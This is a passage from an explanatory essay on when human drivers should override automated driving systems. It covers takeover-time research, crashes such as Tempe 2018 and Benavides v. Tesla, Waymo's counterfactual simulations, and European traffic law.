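Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. These figures measure willingness as well as ability, since drivers who have time to wait do so. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers under no time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure.

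For Level 2 systems like Nelson's, the average in the meta-analysis was 2.14 seconds. If a driver took that long to cancel false emergency braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car would already have slowed by 36 mph, compared with 25 mph if the driver took 1.5 seconds.

### The slowest drivers

Averages provide little information about the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis pooled means, so individual drivers could have taken much longer than average. They also note that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

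*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses and commonly follow a log-normal curve. If these did, about 5% of the drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 0.8% would need more than 10. The ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 allows before a minimal risk manoeuvre would therefore be enough for nearly all of them, and the rest would depend on the manoeuvre for protection.

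Liang and colleagues find that giving drivers more warning time than they need improves outcomes up to a point, after which outcomes get worse. One reason is that a driver who looks up at an early request to take over and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. That could help with roadworks the car has detected in advance, but not with an error the software hasn't noticed.

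Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of just 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, but those were test vehicles, whose drivers were at work and expected trouble. Simulator volunteers expect it too. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself, whereas a Level 3 user on the road might have been watching a film for an hour.

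### Why touching the controls is not yet control

A driver responding to a request to take over looks up, puts hands on the wheel, works out what is happening, then deliberately brakes or steers. Some of these steps are close to reflexes. Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes across situations, while the time to the first deliberate action varies a great deal. To measure that deliberate action, Gold and colleagues ignored steering of less than 2 degrees and braking of less than 10% of the pedal's travel.

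*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that how quickly drivers looked at the road and switched modes depended mainly on their awareness of the situation, while their speed in taking deliberate control depended more on spare capacity, the attention left over from whatever else they were doing. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready.

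Drivers who take over quickly may also control the car less well. In Sekadakis and Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies, as summarised by NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration and more wandering in the lane. Urgent situations probably cause both the quick takeovers and the rough driving, so this doesn't prove that the same drivers would have done better by waiting.

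The best evidence from real roads comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a study of 16,446 recordings of Level 2 systems switching off, from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was just keeping its lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, without waiting for the car to alert them.

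In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Some of that decline occurs because the cars keep getting closer until the driver's braking takes effect. A car 25 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 5 seconds. If the driver's braking has no effect for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 19 metres and the time to collision to 3.8 seconds, even if the driver has done nothing wrong. A system that gives up control at the first touch of the brake therefore leaves the driver without help while the danger is still growing. Wang and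 Zhou recommend that the car keep assessing the risk after the handover.

They also modelled how people brake in response to *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car let the vehicle ahead loom more than the model predicted a human would, which meant the car was braking later than they would have.

The recordings start from takeovers, so they can't show how often a driver should have intervened and didn't. The drivers also had openpilot, an open-source driving system, in their cars and are probably more interested in the technology than most owners.

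### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

When the car makes a mistake without warning, even a driver who is looking at the road may respond late. In *A comparative simulator study of reaction times to yellow traffic light*, Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2021) tested roughly the reverse of Nelson's case, with an automated car that failed to stop for a real traffic light. Its drivers reacted more slowly than people driving manually, and their reactions to the first failure differed significantly from their reactions to later ones.

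Rossi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that automation adds 1 to 1.5 seconds to a driver's reaction time. In their test of manual driving, the light turned yellow 95 metres before the stop line on a road with a 70 km/h limit. At that speed, a driver who reacts after 1 second can stop by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds longer has to brake at about 4.1, which is firm but manageable, though the same delay could be fatal on a motorway with a stopped lorry ahead.

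*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a highly reliable system for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits to the drivers, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

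Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. The car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, so they had good reason to think it would handle the situation. A driver might also choose to hit a rubbish bag, but the test included another car as an obstacle too.

In January 2018, a Tesla was following another vehicle in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. According to the NTSB, the US crash investigation agency, the Tesla then accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph.

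When the car brakes in error, a driver who believes that it is usually right may assume that it has detected something and let it slow, even when an override would help.

### Attention over months of ordinary driving

Test-track studies can't measure how people behave once they are used to a system. Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, recorded owners over about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of them on Autopilot. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot switched off, 8,682 of which involved a tricky situation, and concluded that the drivers remained functionally vigilant, meaning they noticed when they needed to intervene and did so.

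In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 cases where the driver switched Autopilot off. They found that drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards.

Both findings can be true, because a driver can look away more often and still catch nearly every error if most errors leave a few seconds to react. The Autopilot of those years also needed help often, which gave its owners regular practice. Bainbridge's argument implies that drivers may find it harder to stay ready for a system that hardly ever fails, so the reassuring result may not hold for current software.

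When a car brakes falsely, a driver who has been watching the road already knows that it was empty ahead and that a van was close behind, but one who has been reading messages has to find out both while the car is slowing.

### What reminders and cameras achieve

Reminders change drivers' behaviour. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. With experience, they responded faster, but they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning stopped. They had learned how to stop the warnings, but not necessarily how to supervise the system. With only 14 drivers, the study is too small to show how common this is.

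Cameras are better at detecting a driver who looks away, but they don't always work. In its report on a 2026 crash, *Digital Trends* cited Tesla's manual for several conditions in which camera monitoring does not work, including when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

Tesla's largest attempt to improve driver supervision has a mixed record. In December 2023 the company recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. It sent them a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate, after a preliminary analysis found crashes in cars that already had it. The update therefore did not prevent every crash, but determining whether it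 had any effect would require comparing crash rates before and after.

### Warnings that arrive with the crash

Drivers can respond to a warning only if it comes early enough. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect the degraded visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In several, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

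NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has found enough evidence to suggest a significant safety problem. NHTSA may still close the case without finding a defect.

Tesla has updated the detection software and concluded from its own analysis that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Nine crashes aren't enough to show how often the warning fails, because nobody has published how often it works. NHTSA also thinks the count may be too low, since gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify crashes that happened with the system engaged.

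Fog and low sun impair the driver's view as well as the camera's, so the driver is slowest to spot a hazard when the software is most likely to miss it. Digital Trends described one driver who said his Tesla failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog as a train was passing. He swerved at the last moment.

An alert can come too late for the driver to prevent a crash. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving under supervised assistance at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, China, where roadworks had closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and three people died. Xiaomi put the car's last recorded speed at about 97 km/h.

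At 116 km/h a car covers between 64 and 129 metres in that time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 65 metres to stop. Drivers in Gold's group with the shorter warning took an average of 2.06 seconds to start braking, which would add 66 metres. The total of 131 metres is more than even the longest estimate of the distance available. This driver reacted faster than that average, but still too late. The car had given a hands-off reminder about eight minutes earlier, but it did not warn of the barrier.

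The driver in a crash at Fairfield, California, may have been asleep and unable to respond to a warning. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, his Tesla drove past flares and cones into a closed section of Interstate 80 and hit a parked patrol car. Two officers inside it were seriously injured, and two more ran out of the way, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. The 22-year-old driver, who was not drunk, told police that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on.

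That statement is still the main evidence. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active, and no later confirmation has appeared. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) noted that the police also did not say whether the car had given any alerts or whether the driver had responded to them. If the driver's account is right, the car missed a marked road closure and its monitoring failed to wake or stop him. If the system was off, the crash is not evidence about supervision. Takeover times don't apply in either case, because the drivers in those experiments were awake, even the ones with their eyes closed.

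Public records may not show whether a driver noticed an error in time to act. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deadly crashes, based on redacted federal filings that list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Knowing that a system was engaged doesn't tell us whether it caused the crash or whether the driver had any chance to prevent it.

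### Deciding whether the car is wrong

A driver whose car brakes unexpectedly doesn't know whether to override it, whereas researchers running a takeover experiment know that the driver should take over. Often the driver has to establish that there is nothing ahead, which takes longer than finding something. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) reports laboratory searches in which people looking for a particular shape and colour took about twice as long per item to decide that the target was absent as to find it. Roads differ from laboratory displays, but the logic is similar, because a driver can confirm that a pedestrian is there with one glimpse but has to check everywhere a pedestrian could be to rule one out.

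Nelson avoided this search because the cause of the error was visible and was named on the screen. A driver whose car brakes for a shadow may have no such clue, and overriding the system within 1.5 seconds would then be closer to a guess than a judgement.

Drivers also intervene for reasons other than a system error. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Many switched the system off because they expected it to fail in bad weather or on an unusual road. Others did so because the steering or speed felt unnatural, a passenger was uneasy, another driver was following too closely, or the car's behaviour embarrassed them.

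Sudden hard braking led some Tesla owners to stop using the driver-assistance system for a while. Respondents connected the braking with Tesla's removal of radar.

A close-following car is a sound reason to cancel braking that seems unnecessary, but embarrassment is a poor one because it has no bearing on whether the hazard is real. In practice, a driver may feel embarrassed and worried about the car behind at the same time, and be unable to separate the two. The interviews can't show how often either leads to a mistake, because Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their respondents from online Tesla communities, 91% of them were men, and the study relied on their own accounts of what they did.

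### How false alarms turn into a habit

Experiments with alarms give some idea of how repeated false braking might affect drivers. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a demanding task while true and false alarms sounded. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if half were true, they responded to about half.

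Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a bad strategy unless people can tell which alarms are true. In the invented example used earlier, about 9% of braking events were for a real hazard. A driver who matched that rate without looking at the road would let the car brake 9% of the time and override it 91% of the time. Because the driver would be choosing without regard to actual hazards, they would also override about 91% of the braking that was needed.

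When the car slows for no visible reason and the driver presses the accelerator, the unpleasant slowing ends at once and nothing bad happens. This rewards the override, and after enough repetitions the driver may press the accelerator before they have finished checking the road. Drivers get little feedback that would correct this habit. For example, if a pedestrian was about to step out but then stayed on the kerb, the driver will remember the braking as a mistake.

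Nor does a long run of harmless overrides prove much. Suppose that 1% of brakings on a road that looks clear are for a real hazard, as in the same example. The chance that the first 50 are all false is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

If each override has a 1% chance of being wrong, most drivers could override 50 times without making a mistake. They would then have good reason to trust the habit, but the risk on the next override would still be 1%.

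Practice also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over control one second faster the second time, and a car at 64 mph travels 29 metres in a second. An owner who has dealt with false braking before is likely to press the right pedal sooner. But the same experience also makes the driver quicker to assume that the car needs correcting.

The effect of a mistaken warning seems to depend on whether the driver can tell what caused it. In *The Influence of Distraction and Driving Context on Driver Response to Imperfect Collision Warning Systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) compared two kinds of mistaken warning in a simulator. Some had no apparent cause, while others came in traffic that explained them, although the driver did not need the help. Warnings without an apparent cause reduced trust and made drivers less likely to respond to later ones, while the understandable warnings had the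 opposite effect.

These experiments tested warnings, and braking may have a stronger effect on drivers because it is harder to ignore. But the results suggest that a display like the one in Nelson's Tesla is useful even when the software is wrong. A driver who sees a traffic light on the screen and the moon through the windscreen can learn to distrust the car about low yellow moons. Without that information, the driver is more likely to learn to distrust automatic braking in general.

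## Whether human overrides make the outcome better or worse

Overriding the car in time may still not improve the outcome, because the car may have been right or about to correct its own mistake. The table gives a real case for each combination.

| | Human overrides | Human does not override |
|---|---|---|
| Car wrong | Boat ramp, February 2026: the owner brakes and stays out of the lake | Tempe, 2018: the test car kills a pedestrian |
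| Car right, or good enough | Mountain View, 2016: the test driver brakes harder than the software would have, and another car hits the test car from behind | Phoenix area, 2020: a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel slows for traffic, and another car hits it from behind |

Both cases in the bottom row ended in a crash, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the wrong party was in control.

The boat ramp is the simplest case. In February 2026 a Tesla drove down the ramp towards a lake, and its owner braked. A needless stop delays the car by a few seconds, while a needed one may save the car and the people in it, so he didn't have to be sure that the car was wrong. A driver needs much stronger grounds to cancel false braking than to add braking, as he did. Still, his braking doesn't prove that the car would have entered the water, since it might have stopped at the edge.

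### The Tempe crash and the one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the software gave Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 mph.

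| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
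| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, which was evidence that she was crossing the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator was to take over if the danger was real. No alert sounded when the delay began.

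When the delay ended, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, enough to stop it in 21 metres if the brakes reached full force immediately. If they took 0.2 seconds to do so, the car would have reached her at about 15 mph, and she might have stepped clear by then. Without the delay, the car would therefore probably have missed her or hit her slowly enough for her to survive.

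NTSB accepted that a short pause could be technically reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms, but objected that Uber had left so little to back it up. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own AEB during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Volvo simulated the crash with AEB on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and it assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also found on a closed course that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

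The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about a second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The average takeover time for Level 2 systems, 2.14 seconds, is near the lower end of that range, so an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

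Uber had made inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the in-car video of operators. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2020 they accused her of negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

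After the crash, Uber phased out the delay, kept the Volvo's AEB on and made the software remember an object's movements when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can usually write software that avoids it, so this result is only weak evidence about how the car would handle an unfamiliar scene.

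### A foot on the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

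The two sides in the resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, agreed on much of what the car did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), pressing the accelerator suspended the 45 mph limit but left the automatic steering on. The dashboard showed an alert that cruise control would not brake, apparently about a minute before the crash. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning of them. AEB never activated, although it could work at up to 90 mph.

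The parties disagreed about whether the car failed to brake because McGee was pressing the accelerator. Tesla contended that accelerating past the set speed disables some features, particularly forward emergency braking (CleanTechnica, 2025). Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes a pre-trial statement in which the company said that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that McGee was "overriding the car's system".

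Tesla (2025) went further in its motion to overturn the verdict, arguing that no car made in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It said tests of that year's most advanced cars showed that none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. It also said no car then on sale braked automatically for a vehicle parked off the road.

The plaintiffs argued that a better design would have prevented the crash by keeping Autopilot off roads like that one, making McGee pay attention, or braking for the Tahoe. The argument about braking was the weakest, because their own expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that AEB should have come on. The argument about attention had more evidence to support it. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back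 into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, thought that Tesla's later recall update would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day. But the plaintiffs' experts also accepted that disabling Autopilot would not have kept him from accelerating.

None of this shows what would have happened if McGee had taken his foot off the pedal. Cruise control could then have braked, but he knew it would not stop for stop signs, and the Tahoe was outside the lane. The car might well have hit it anyway, at 45 mph and with about half the energy. Looking up would have helped much more. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

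In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned most of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation at about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that Tesla had presented no new arguments that justified overturning it (Electrek, 2026).

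Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in its support. The victims' side replied that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

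McGee pressed the accelerator because he wanted to go faster, not to correct an error, and he kept his foot down long after any reason to override had passed. Drivers use the same pedal to cancel false braking. A tap cancels one slowdown, but a driver who keeps pressing may also cancel the braking for whatever comes next. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

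### Braking harder than the software

An override that adds braking can also end in a collision. On 20 August 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars was approaching a crosswalk without traffic lights on a six-lane road in Mountain View, California. The software detected a pedestrian entering the crosswalk and began to brake. The test driver took over and braked harder, and the car stopped short of the crosswalk. A driver changing lanes behind it then rear-ended it.

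Google's engineers replayed the incident without the takeover. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) reported that the software would also have stopped safely, braking slightly less hard and stopping a bit closer to the crosswalk.

A small difference in braking could have mattered to the driver behind. If the car was travelling at 35 mph, the speed of traffic on that road, and the test driver braked at 4 metres per second squared where the software would have used 3.5, the software's stop would have been about 4 metres longer and taken about half a second more. These braking rates are invented. Waymo said there was no way to know whether the software would have avoided the crash.

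It also called the driver "100% correct" to brake. That seems fair, because the driver could see a pedestrian in the road and could not know exactly how the software would finish the stop. Waiting to find out would have risked a much worse crash than the one that happened.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

People can also make a driverless car's decision worse when they intervene remotely. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

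NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

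The car had stopped correctly, then drove on after the human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Although the assistant was advising the car rather than controlling it, the effect was much like that of a mistaken override. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant made the mistake.

The software is not necessarily better at this than people are. Texas officials said that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January case came after that recall. A wrong "No" about a school bus could kill a child, whereas a needless wait only delays a few vehicles. A better design might keep the car stopped until the assistant had confirmed that the signals were off, or until a second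 assistant agreed.

### Replaying the drive without the takeover

Google's replay in 2016 was an early use of the method that could best settle whether overrides help. Engineers take a real takeover and simulate what the car would have done without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does this:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor recordings. They run the software version that the car was using at the time and calculate where it would have gone.
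2. They compare that path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid a crash.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate how badly the crash would have hurt people.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with an example of needless braking. A car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and its operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. The driver behind doesn't have to slow down. If the simulated car brakes while the recorded car behind keeps going, the simulation shows a rear-end crash that probably would not have happened, because a real driver would have responded to the brake lights.

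Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, and to 65,000 miles driven without anyone at the wheel, up to September 2020. The cars were in 20 real collisions or minor contacts. In another 27 cases, the operator took over and there was no contact, but the simulation showed one without the takeover. Two of the 20 real contacts would also have been somewhat worse if the operator had not acted. The researchers count those two as simulated, so their published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

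On these figures, operators prevented about one contact every 226,000 miles. More than 99.9% of takeovers prevented none, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers in all. Most were probably routine, because the count included every time automated driving ended, whatever the reason.

The few overrides that mattered prevented some of the worst crashes. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, but five of those happened only in simulations of what would have followed without an override. In one of the five, the Waymo car stopped for a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane, which then hit it at 29 mph. None of the 47 would have been likely to cause life-threatening injuries.

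In one simulated crash, the software slowed the car almost to a stop during a left turn, and a driver following too fast and too closely hit it at 16 mph. In reality, the operator had taken over and no crash occurred. Schwall and colleagues don't say whether the car had a good reason to brake, but the case suggests that cancelling a slowdown can prevent a rear-end crash.

### How far to trust the simulations

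The results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, while real drivers vary widely. Suppose a car at 35 mph slows by 15 mph with another car one second (15.6 metres) behind. If the driver behind responds after 1 second, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres and the cars do not collide. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds, the gap would shrink by 16.8 metres, so they collide. A model in which everyone responds after 1 second would show no collision, even if one real driver in twenty would have crashed.

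Sometimes the researchers assumed the opposite. They judged that the wrong-way driver was probably impaired or exhausted and would not have tried to avoid the crash. If that driver would have swerved, the operator's takeover may not have prevented a crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated crashes might not have happened in reality, and that others might have happened where the simulation showed none. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also calls it critical to understand how people would have reacted, and relies on neither simulation nor road driving alone.

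All five researchers also had a conflict of interest, because they worked for Waymo, which was preparing to remove its operators and wanted the public to trust the result. The model of human behaviour is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the simulations. An overly optimistic model would produce fewer simulated crashes, making the software look safer and the operators less useful. Waymo did publish every contact it found, including those its operators had prevented, which makes the results more credible than a bare claim of safety.

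Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how well ordinary owners would do. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn against treating these operators as typical drivers. The cars also drove only on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and ran 2019 software. The paper doesn't separately count takeovers that caused a crash or made one worse, so it measures the benefit of overrides better than their harm.

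### What crash records leave out

Without such simulations, people tend to judge overrides from crash records, which are badly skewed because a successful override usually leaves no crash to record. In Waymo's data, crash records would have included the 20 real contacts but none of the 27 that operators prevented.

Crash records leave out the crashes that overrides prevent, so they can make overriding look harmful when it helps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers of one car model prevent 100 crashes in a year by overriding the system and cause 10. Another 40 crashes happen because the system made a mistake and nobody overrode it. The records would show 50 crashes, 10 of which followed an override, and none of the 100 that overrides prevented. Someone reading them might conclude that drivers should not override the system, although overriding prevented ten times as many crashes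 as it caused.

Uber's records include an incident before the Tempe crash in which an operator took control of a test car because an oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane. The operator steered away and hit a parked car. The damage to the parked car is in the records, but whether the operator avoided a head-on collision cannot be determined from them.

Override counts don't show whether the driver was right to override. A driver who cancels false braking and one who cancels braking for a pedestrian who then steps back both appear in the data as an override with no crash. Telling them apart requires replaying the sensor recordings, and usually only the manufacturer has both the recordings and the software, which can be a serious obstacle. Electrek reports that the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had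 told the plaintiffs did not exist.

An independent body with access to the recordings could run simulations like Waymo's on overrides by ordinary owners. It would need to test several possible reactions from the driver behind instead of one, and to count the crashes that overrides caused as well as those they prevented. For false braking, it should also replay cases where the driver let the car slow down, to see whether pressing the accelerator would have helped.

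## Who is required to step in, and who is blamed

Few drivers will see a simulation of what their car would have done without them, but a court may have to decide whether they should have stepped in. The answer depends mainly on the level of automation and the kind of error. Traffic law covers a car that fails to slow for a real red light much more fully than one that slows for a yellow moon, as Nelson's did.

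### The Vienna Convention

Much of Europe's traffic law follows the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The United States never joined it, so it didn't apply to Nelson. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and Article 13 requires the driver to keep it under control in all circumstances. Read strictly, these articles rule out both braking that the driver can't cancel and reading a book at the wheel.

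Two amendments have loosened the treaty's older articles. Article 8(5bis) accepts systems that influence how a car drives if they meet the UN's technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Because an override is only one way to comply, the treaty supports the driver's final authority less firmly than the older articles suggest. This amendment took effect for Germany in March 2016. According to a briefing for the German parliament, Level 3 driving had to be regarded as unlawful or at least problematic until the law changed, because it lets drivers turn their attention to other things.

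Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver counts as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. The article applies only in the country whose law the system satisfies. Neither amendment specifies when a person must step in, so each country must decide that for itself.

### Supervised driver assistance

At Level 2, the driver must always watch the road and intervene when needed. In December 2022, a man hung weights on the steering wheel of his Tesla Model 3, covered the cabin camera and slept for at least 8 km of motorway. Prosecutors thought he had broken Germany's rules for Level 3 cars, but Bavaria's highest court disagreed in *Verwendung hoch- oder vollautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen durch Manipulation von Kontrollmechanismen* (BayObLG, 2024). The judges reasoned that Tesla had built the car to stop drivers from turning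 their attention from the road, and that an owner can't raise a car's level by defeating its safeguards. Ordinary traffic law therefore applied, and the man had to pay a €250 fine.

The German government warned in a 2021 report to parliament that turning away from the road may still count as negligence in a car that has only driver assistance (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren*).

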